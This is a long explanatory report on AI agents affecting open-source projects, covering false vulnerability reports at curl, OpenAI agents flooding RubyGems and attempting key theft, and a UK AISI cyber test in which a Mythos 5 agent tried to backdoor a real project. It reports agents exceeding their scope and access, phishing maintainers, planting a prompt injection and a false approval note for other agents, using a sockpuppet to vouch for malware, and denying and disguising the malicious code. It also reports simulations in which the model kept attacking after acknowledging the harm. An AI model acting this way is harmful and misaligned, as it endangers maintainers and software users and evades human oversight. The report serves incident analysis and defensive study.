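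Shambaugh has since called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and that platforms would have to enforce. GitHub's terms already made the account holder responsible, but there was no way to reach that person. Traceable ownership would help most with careless operators, as this one appears to have been. It would help less against someone who registers under a false identity. Shambaugh also acknowledges that safety measures at the large AI companies can't control open models running on people's own computers.

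## Floods of machine-written reports, patches and packages, 2025 to 2026

The dispute at matplotlib was about a single patch, but other maintainers have had more trouble with the number of submissions. In 2025 the developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, received so many false reports of security flaws that they stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI uploaded more than 2,000 packages in two days to RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for about four days.

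### False vulnerability reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full time since 2019. He estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty through the company HackerOne, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 by the time it closed.

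For years, a little over 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless machine output, and a decline in the quality of reports that didn't look machine-written. He suspected that AI had misled their senders too. He complained that many people exaggerated their findings and argued about them at length, but rarely offered a fix.

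A false report of this kind takes more work to reject than a bad patch. curl runs about 200 automated checks on each pull request, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. Stenberg said in January that AI-written pull requests had therefore not been a problem for the project. A vulnerability report describes a possible flaw, so a person has to work out whether the flaw is real.

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up the bounty. He added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He rejected the popular suggestion of charging a small fee for each report because international payments would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings.

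curl was not a typical case. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volume had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly over the same four quarters. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation for curl's trouble, but the other projects paid too, so it can't be the whole explanation. He left open why curl suffered more.

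### What happened after the bounty ended

The project dropped the rewards and told people to report vulnerabilities through GitHub. GitHub's system wasn't good enough, so in March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. By then the reports had changed. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, describes more reports than ever, almost all prepared with AI and most of them very good.

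| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | A little over 15% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Reports arrived about twice as fast in spring 2026, so in the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, there would have been about 200. At least 30 of those would have been confirmed, at least six times as many as before. About 170 would not have been vulnerabilities, compared with 95 to 100 in 2025. More of these now pointed to an ordinary bug worth fixing, so checking them was less often wasted work, but there were many more to check.

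Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. It was meant to remove the incentive to report invented flaws, and those reports did largely disappear. But AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, and people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal social media poll that they saw the same trend. People with the same experience were more likely to answer, but most of those projects had not just closed a bounty. The total number of reports rose after the bounty ended, which Stenberg had said in January might happen.

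Scans with AI tools have also helped curl's developers directly, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and sent the project a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three as false alarms. Axios reports that the company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

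Some developers expect the number of real findings to fall. A HAProxy developer commented on Stenberg's April post that the project was working through a backlog of old bugs, some dating back more than ten years, and might get fewer reports afterwards. Another reader, replying to a similar prediction, said programmers would keep adding new bugs. Both can be right, because a project can clear its backlog and still receive more reports than it did before 2025.

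The work was wearing maintainers out. Before the middle of 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg spent nearly all his time on them, and wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The project refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August 2026 to give its maintainers a holiday. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg said the break had gone "fine" and called it "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

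The break carried some risk, since anyone who found a serious flaw in July had no way to report it to the maintainers. Stenberg had good reason to think such a discovery unlikely, because curl had published no high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, despite the extra scrutiny. The same break would be riskier for a project with a worse record.

### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems accepts packages from anyone with an account, and nobody reviews them first. On 11 May 2026 the security company Mend noticed more than 120 new packages that did not look like normal releases. Some contacted British government websites when installed. Others contained attempts to find weaknesses in RubyGems itself. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them.

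Within a day, newly created accounts had uploaded far more packages. RubyGems closed registration on 12 May. According to the status notices copied by IsDown (2026), an outage-tracking service, the flood had stopped by 13 May, and RubyGems had blocked the accounts and removed more than 500 malicious packages. It kept registration closed until 16 May while it tightened its limits on new accounts. Existing users could still publish packages, and everyone could still install them.

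Estimates of the flood's size vary widely. The later investigation counted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, written while registration was still closed, mentions tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. Some of the gap may be because RubyGems counted only packages it considered malicious, while Mend's total includes many that were empty. A Mend employee took part in the response, but the company was also advertising the product that had raised the alarm, and it gave no exact number. The lower figure is safer because the investigators based it on packages they could examine.

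At the time, nobody could work out what the flood was for. Many packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of the London councils of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. The security company Socket could not tell whether the packages were spam, a trial of a self-spreading program, a misdirected data collector or a deliberate test of the registry. Mend concluded from the repeated focus on government sites that "someone planned this."

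### The attribution to OpenAI

On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that the packages came from a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Sydney Von Arx runs the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group. The three examined the public packages and spoke to RubyGems. They dated the first package to 5 May and found that the activity had resumed after registration reopened, with five packages on 26 and 27 May and 83 on 18 June.

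They also found that the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that hosts documentation for Ruby packages, and on 12 May tried to steal the keys that RubyGems users need to publish. With such a key, an outsider could release a package in a trusted developer's name. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any theft succeeded. RubyGems fixed the weakness in July, after somebody else discovered it.

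The most obvious clue to who made the packages was the names. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can use those letters, including someone who wants OpenAI to be blamed. A detector also classed sampled packages as written entirely by AI, but that doesn't show whose AI wrote them.

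A comparison with an earlier incident was more persuasive. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx had recently helped to show that AI agents took over a little-used German wiki in May and used it as a message board to share answers to a timed research task. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the June RubyGems packages targeted 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages targeted different files of a similar kind, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had also used heavily.

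The matching files therefore support the attribution of the 83 June packages much more strongly than the attribution of the 2,000 May packages. For the May packages, the investigators had to rely on similar methods, similar targets and the names. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing part. He also pointed out a code comment in which an agent described its program as a "malicious crawler".

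Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the investigators called the evidence circumstantial and that RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, but it did not publish a list of packages, so some of the packages may have come from elsewhere.

OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) adds that the company thought this had happened during a training run, was in touch with RubyGems and would continue to investigate.

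The statement is consistent with everything the investigators found, but it does not mention the attempt to steal keys. Collecting council agendas is a benign task, but the agents did it by flooding a service run for other people. Both the flooding and the attempted theft were outside the scope of the task. An observer can infer little from the damage alone. Mend reasonably took the flood for a planned attack, but if OpenAI's account is right, no person chose RubyGems as a target.

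Only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, so the investigators don't know why the agents chose this route. They understood from conversations with people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). Willison saw two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, or it had found the attack and said nothing. OpenAI might also have found it and still been checking. In any case, RubyGems went four months without knowing whose agents had tried to steal its users' keys.

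### The hackerbot-claw account

Accounts that describe themselves as researchers may also be hard to judge. In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, whose profile described it as an autonomous security research agent, probed the automated build systems of well-known public repositories for weaknesses. The security company StepSecurity reported that the targets included Microsoft and Datadog projects and that the account ran its own code in several of the systems it tried.

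The projects had not agreed to any research. A security researcher normally reports a weakness privately without exploiting it, but this account exploited what it found. Its profile is the main public evidence that it was an AI agent working alone, and whoever ran the account could have written anything there. The account's description of itself made no practical difference to the maintainers, who had to treat it as an intruder either way.

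### How volume weakens review

The false reports to curl made the project less safe, even though none contained an attack, because the people who checked them also fix real flaws. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of unplanned work. At that rate, 200 reports would take one person 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work.

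Most maintainers don't have those hours, so they must spend less time on each report or let reports wait. Someone with eight hours a week can spend four hours on each of two reports, but only half an hour on each of 16. Maintainers probably catch less when they read in a hurry, as the Chromium OS reviews suggest.

Waiting is also more dangerous than it was. Stenberg notices that separate people now send very detailed reports of the same flaw, which suggests that they are finding it independently with their tools. If several honest people can find a flaw within a few weeks, so can an attacker. In April, Stenberg wrote that it was probably a good time for criminals, who could use the same tools before projects caught up.

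A high share of false reports also tempts maintainers to stop reading at the first sign of machine writing. When fewer than one report in twenty is real, a maintainer who dismisses every report unread will be right more than 95% of the time but will miss every real vulnerability. Few would go that far. The funding programme Alpha-Omega says that each false report wastes a maintainer's day and "makes the next legitimate report harder to act on". The problem eased at curl when the quality of reports improved, because machine writing was no longer a sign that a report was wrong.

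At RubyGems, the harmful packages arrived among large numbers of empty ones. The security team had to remove packages, block accounts and repair the sign-up system within about two days. The weakness that the agents tried to use against RubyGems users stayed open until July. Nobody can know whether the team would have found it sooner in a quiet week, but an attacker could create such a flood on purpose to hide one serious attempt.

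Large projects have absorbed most of this so far. curl has several people on its security team and customers who pay for some of their time. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, told Axios that "we're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this".

### Disclosure rules and bans

Many projects have tried to manage AI contributions by asking people to disclose them. The Linux kernel project took up the question after an undisclosed case. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a maintainer of the kernel's stable releases, told a conference that a language model had written an entire patch already merged under Levin's name. Levin had reviewed and tested the code, but nothing in the patch showed that a model had written it. Some developers thought reviewers should have been told, because a model makes different mistakes from an experienced colleague.

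After long discussion, the kernel's developers decided to allow AI assistance under conditions that are now part of the kernel's documentation. The person who submits a patch must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Contributors should name the tool they used in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

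A rule like this gives honest contributors a clear standard and lets reviewers check disclosed patches for particular mistakes, but it does not detect undisclosed AI use. Stenberg's form stopped working after a handful of reports because reporters expected a worse reception if they told the truth. Vanderose likewise found that people who sent low-quality AI pull requests seldom disclosed their use of AI. The kernel's rule may work better because it does not penalize honest answers.

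Other projects refuse AI-written contributions altogether. The Linux distribution Gentoo has done so since April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. Matplotlib's rule is less strict and requires a human who understands the change. A ban saves time when a contribution is obviously machine-written, because a maintainer can close the request without judging the code. When it isn't obvious, a ban has the same weakness as a disclosure rule, and it gives people who used AI carefully a reason to hide it.

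A ban is also harder to apply to vulnerability reports than to patches. A project loses little by refusing a patch, because the program stays as it was, but a vulnerability remains even if the project doesn't read the report. Stenberg has therefore rejected advice to ignore AI-written reports, arguing that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

People who use AI to look for flaws can also do more of the checking themselves. Alpha-Omega describes a plan by Ruby Central, the non-profit behind RubyGems, to hire a few security engineers who will run AI-assisted reviews of the most important Ruby packages and verify the findings before contacting maintainers. Paid engineers would then do checking that otherwise falls to volunteers. But the plan needs funding, and it wouldn't stop strangers from sending maintainers unchecked output from their own tools.

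### Limits on strangers

GitHub has long let projects temporarily restrict comments and pull requests to people who have contributed before. In February 2026 it added permanent settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people it has allowed to change its code.

These settings work whether or not contributors are honest about using AI, and maintainers don't have to read submissions for them to work. But a project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators rejects careful beginners along with careless agents. The limits would not have helped curl, where the trouble came through vulnerability reports, or RubyGems, where the packages did not need anyone's approval.

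In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that lets a project require newcomers to have someone it trusts vouch for them before they can contribute. Debian has a similar rule for new developers. Vouching takes less effort than reading every stranger's code, but it makes contributing harder for newcomers who know nobody in the project, because they first have to find a sponsor.

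The number of newcomers such rules turn away is hard to estimate, because people who give up before sending anything leave no record. At RubyGems, no new developer could register for about four days, while established publishers noticed little. When curl ended its bounty, skilled researchers lost the reward along with people who invented flaws, although the flow of good reports since then suggests that most of the skilled researchers didn't need it.

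The longer-term harm may be greater. Today's maintainers were once strangers submitting a first patch, and a project that closes itself to strangers has nobody to take over when a maintainer leaves. A lone volunteer who restricts pull requests for a year may get badly needed rest but lose the person who would have shared the work. A temporary limit, or one that leaves newcomers another way to take part, such as a discussion forum, avoids most of this loss. A permanent limit makes more sense for a project that never wanted outside code.

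Limits on contributions from strangers do not apply to trusted accounts such as Jia Tan's at xz. The kernel patch written by a language model also came from someone whose work other developers had good reason to accept. The limits can help indirectly with such cases if a project uses the time saved to have a second person review its own maintainers' changes. But if the project reviews less overall, a patient attacker has more reason to spend a year or two becoming a collaborator.

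## An AI agent under government test attacks a real project, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to its task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had told the agent to break into a simulated network. The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells only to selected customers for cybersecurity work. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm.

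### The test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. OpenAI (2026), which supplied one of the models, adds that the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a protected piece of data.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which normally block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to know the most a model could do.

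Each agent worked in a sandbox that isolated it from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. But the agents could still reach the internet, so the sandbox protected the operator but not outsiders, as was also true of the matplotlib agent's virtual machine.

### What the count shows

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which leaves one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

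| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI did not design the exercise to compare the models' conduct, so the table is not a ranking. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate" and points out that AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

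Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both models had been equally prone to do so and every run had been independent, Mythos 5 would have accounted for nine or more of the ten out-of-scope runs less than 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may have been tested under different conditions. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task harder, and a model that received more of them would have had more reason to look for another way in.

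The runs weren't independent, because an agent's conduct depended partly on what earlier agents had done. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's first out-of-scope action also began with an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.

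The number of actions also depends on how the investigators divided up the agents' behaviour. As OpenAI describes it, GPT-5.6 Sol's first action included using the credential, trying to recover an account and registering with outside services, which another investigator might have counted as three actions. In its second action, the model opened a server holding attack code to the internet, though the set-up didn't work. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one Mythos 5 agent.

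### A wrong guess about the target

That agent first tried to solve the challenge within the rules and failed. It then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and searched the site for the software the machine might be downloading, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

According to The Hacker News, the agent found a developer's project whose name matched a keyword from the range's fictional setting. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test machine's records of internet addresses. Neither developer had any connection with AISI, and the agent treated two coincidences as a discovery. GitHub hosts so many projects that a search for almost any ordinary word will find one, and unrelated people can share an email domain.

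The agent decided to put a backdoor into software that one of the developers maintained, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine in the range, and take control of that machine. The software had no link to the range, so the plan would have failed even if the maintainer had merged the code. But The Hacker News reports that the merged code would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through its release process, anyone who later downloaded the program.

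A similar coincidence had misled an OpenAI model in a test by the company Irregular. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. A configuration error had given the model internet access it wasn't supposed to have, whereas AISI had granted access on purpose.

### The pull request and the other approaches

The agent researched both developers and opened a pull request that appeared to fix a crash. It wrote that it had reviewed its own work and thought the change was ready to merge.

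The agent also tried several ways to get around the review. It sent both developers emails under invented identities. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that some of these emails carried malicious downloads meant to capture login details so that the agent could merge the pull request itself. On another project by the same maintainer, it posted a bug report containing a prompt injection aimed at the maintainer's AI coding agent. Willison (2026) describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows a false message, left for the next AI agent, that the pull request had been approved and only needed merging.

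Careful review of the pull request would not have been enough to protect the project, because the maintainer could have refused the code and still lost control by opening a malicious email or letting an AI tool act on the bug report. AISI says it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

GitHub interrupted the agent at least once, suspending its account after it had created several malicious repositories. The agent then appealed the suspension.

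### Demir's warning and the maintainer's refusal

Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, wrote in the pull request's discussion thread that it contained malware and that nobody should merge it. While investigating, he also found the prompt injection in the bug report.

The agent denied that its code downloaded or ran anything. It then altered the pull request to make it look harmless and claimed that the malicious code was left over by accident from private testing, which contradicted the denial. The Hacker News counts three versions of the malicious code, each introduced after someone objected to the previous one. The agent kept pressing the maintainer to merge throughout the argument.

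The agent then joined the thread from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found no malware. It used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning in the technical report shows that it had planned the second account's comment to look like an independent opinion.

This nearly worked on Demir. SC Media, citing his interview with Reuters, reports that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts replied. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

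Two accounts defended the code and only Demir objected, but the majority was wrong. Demir could settle the question because he was able to test the code instead of relying on anyone's word. The test carried a small risk, since according to the diagram Willison describes, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of a suspicious outsider, presumably Demir. AISI says that some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, and this may be one of them.

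The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained malware.

### Whether human vigilance stopped the attack

AISI wrote that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. The pull request's history supports this, since no automatic check kept the malicious code from reaching the maintainer and a person recognised it.

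AISI's post says that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code. The press accounts credit Demir with raising the alarm, and The Hacker News calls him a bystander. A project can expect its maintainer to look at each pull request, but it can't rely on a stranger to examine one unasked and then check again after two people tell him he is wrong.

It is harder to say how close the attack came to succeeding. The maintainer had not approved the code when Demir gave the warning, and might have found the malware alone or rejected the patch for another reason. The warning probably still helped, since a general instruction to look for security problems had a large effect in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, and Demir's message was more specific.

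Technical measures also contributed more than AISI's sentence suggests. Demir used the isolated environment to run the code without endangering his own computer and an AI model to help him understand it, and GitHub suspended one account. AISI's own security monitoring eventually led it to shut the agent down, though the shutdown would not have removed any code that users had already installed.

AISI had removed the most relevant technical barrier, the model's misuse filters. With them on, the model might have stopped much earlier. The narrow margin is therefore better evidence of the risk from attackers who use a model without such filters, for instance an open one running on their own machines, than of the risk from models that companies sell to the public. A maintainer facing such an attacker would have no more protection than this maintainer had.

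The case adds little to the evidence on how often reviewers catch malicious patches. AISI has the agents' records and can look for attempts that no victim noticed, but nobody can estimate a rate from one malicious pull request, even with a complete record.

### Thirty-four hours compared with xz

Nearly 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first patch to xz and the release of the backdoor, roughly 600 times the agent's 34 hours.

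Jia Tan spent most of those months doing useful work to earn the right to make releases, then needed nobody's approval and got a backdoor into several Linux distributions. The agent asked a stranger to accept its code on the first day. Neither it nor the account that vouched for it had a history that would have made a maintainer inclined to trust it, and the agent got nothing merged.

The two attackers used some similar methods. Unfamiliar accounts spoke up for both, and both attackers changed their code when somebody noticed a problem. The agent took these steps in a day and a half, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

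The speed matters mainly because a failed attempt wastes little time. A person who has spent two years on one project loses all of that work if somebody notices the backdoor, while an agent that fails after 34 hours can start again elsewhere. Someone who wanted to attack projects deliberately could also run many agents at once, so the total risk could be higher even if each attempt were much less likely to succeed than Jia Tan's was.

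An agent is not necessarily limited to quick attempts, since software can build up a record of contributions as a person can. In AISI's test, agents passed accounts and instructions to later agents, which was a crude way for an identity to outlast a single run. A slow attack like the one on xz would need this kind of continuity, but the July incident does not show that an agent could keep up a false identity for two years.

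### How AISI found out and whom it told

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. SC Media reports that AISI also suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Anthropic models.

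The out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July and went on for up to three days before AISI noticed them through general monitoring of its systems. Demir and the maintainer were dealing with the agent without knowing that a government institute was running it.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left on the site and notified the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted the others affected. SC Media lists the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among those AISI informed. OpenAI says it heard on 3 August.

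AISI came forward unasked and left Demir's name and the project's out of its report. That was much better than what happened at RubyGems, which went four months without knowing whose agents had flooded it, and better than the matplotlib case, in which Shambaugh had to appeal publicly to an unknown operator. Telling people afterwards does not settle whether AISI should have exposed Demir and the project to the risk.

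### AISI's account of the causes

AISI says the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistent search for a solution.

SC Media reports that in some runs, agents on the newer, harder range received the older range's instructions by mistake. According to Anthropic's account, as relayed by Constantin, these instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme solutions, but it does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even with the correct instructions. An agent given an impossible task can also stop and report that it is stuck.

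OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. But the instructions did not specify how the agents could use the internet or prohibit them from deceiving people. AISI had thought it unclear whether a model trained to respect its developers' intentions needed instructions on either point.

A human tester with the same list would have understood that a stranger's project wasn't on it. The agent's false theory made this less clear, because it held that the project supplied software to a machine the agent was allowed to attack. It is also uncertain how far the agent recognised that its targets were real. AISI called its first findings on this mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often decided without good grounds that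 its targets were simulated.

AISI also blames its own arrangements. When models were less capable, it had decided to allow internet access, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It did not monitor the agents' actions in real time, so it could not block them.

Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Given that and the disabled filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI's report, published the day before Willison's post, describes both choices as common practice in the field. That is fair for the filters, which evaluators remove to see what a model can do, but it is a weaker defence of the open internet access. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited these agents but chose not to.

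### Changes to testing and the outside review

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and a review of how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, and could resume most of its evaluations. Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

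Network controls should protect maintainers the most, because an agent can't send pull requests without access to GitHub. These controls are awkward to design because agents also download legitimate tools from GitHub. AISI would need to let agents download files without posting anything, or supply the tools in advance. Supplying the tools makes a test less realistic but is much easier to check.

Live monitoring could catch what the network controls let through. It has to be fast, because a malicious email can do damage within minutes. It also has to recognise when a harmless-looking comment on a pull request is part of an attack.

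AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks remove one reason for agents to go out of scope, though some agents did so without that reason. Explicit instructions not to deceive real people would probably help too, but they depend on the model obeying them. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

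The institute is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

On 4 August, AISI said it intended to work on an independent review with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, and that the two were still settling the scope. A separate METR investigation covers four other incidents, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests built by another company. Anthropic signed an agreement for that investigation and gave METR wide access to its records, but the agreement does not cover AISI's test.

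AISI and Anthropic have each published a further analysis of the model's behaviour. In its analysis, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Both organisations have an interest in how the incident looks, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. An outside reviewer with the full records could check whether AISI missed any out-of-scope actions, and whether it should have seen the danger earlier.

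### Legal and community reactions

Several commentators treated the incident as part of a pattern. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, described it as "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported it alongside the Irregular case.

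AISI advised organisations to get the basics of cybersecurity right and to be careful when verifying code from outside. The OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation had given more specific advice two years earlier, after the xz attack. One of the warning signs they listed was an endorsement from an unknown account, which is what the sockpuppet account provided in July. They also recommended a second reviewer, who would have regularly made the kind of check that Demir made by chance.

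The law firm Pinsent Masons headlined its report *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. "Unprompted" is accurate in that nobody told the agent to attack this project or to deceive anyone. But AISI had told it to carry out a cyberattack, given it internet access and removed the filters that might have stopped it, all of which matters for deciding who is responsible.

GitHub found that the agents broke its terms of service, which are a contract between the site and its users. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 require a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. AISI authorised attacks only on its own range and says it did not anticipate what the agent would do outside it. The agent itself cannot be prosecuted because it is not a person.

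Anyone suing AISI for negligence would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and AISI's admission that it was slow to reconsider internet access would help them. But English law generally also requires proof of damage. AISI reports none, and courts seldom award compensation for losses like the hours that Demir and the maintainer spent on the pull request.

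## Simulated maintainers: repeating the attack without real targets

After the July attack, AISI wanted to know why Mythos 5 had targeted a stranger's project and whether other models would do the same. Its researchers recreated the situation in simulations where another language model played the internet, GitHub and the maintainer, so nothing an agent did could reach a real person. Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replay, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In a second study, with 100 new scenarios, it tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, while two of the eight models tested never did.

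Some models suspected that they were in a simulation or being tested, so the rates may not reflect how they would behave on a real project.

### How the simulation works

In AISI's simulation, a second language model reads each of the agent's commands and, instead of running it, writes a plausible result, such as a web page, an error message or a maintainer's reply. AISI used its own version of Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the results. As in July, AISI switched off the agents' misuse filters, but this time the agents had no internet access.

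Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July run from a summary of the agent's earlier work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long tasks the software regularly replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious pull request and edited it to make different versions. The original referred to real people as "personas", which wrongly implied that they were part of the exercise, so the researchers used neutral wording in every version.

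They then added as many as 16 clarifications. In some, they weakened the agent's theory, for example by noting that a developer's link to the exercise was a coincidence of names. In others, they stated directly that the developers were outside the authorised targets or that the attack would affect real people.

The researchers either let a model continue the task from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. This let them compare a model's actions with its answers when it had the same information. Each model continued the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs.

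### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications in the summary. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

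They also tried a version with all 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This section said the developers were real and out of scope, and told the agent to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 31%.

The explicit prohibition therefore worked most of the time, while 16 statements of fact had not worked at all. The three failures are still worrying, but the test was unusual because the prohibition appeared in what looked like the agent's own notes, which still listed the attack among the next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that such limits would normally come from the user or from a developer's standing instructions to the model. Mythos 5 might have obeyed the same words more reliably if they had come from either of those sources.

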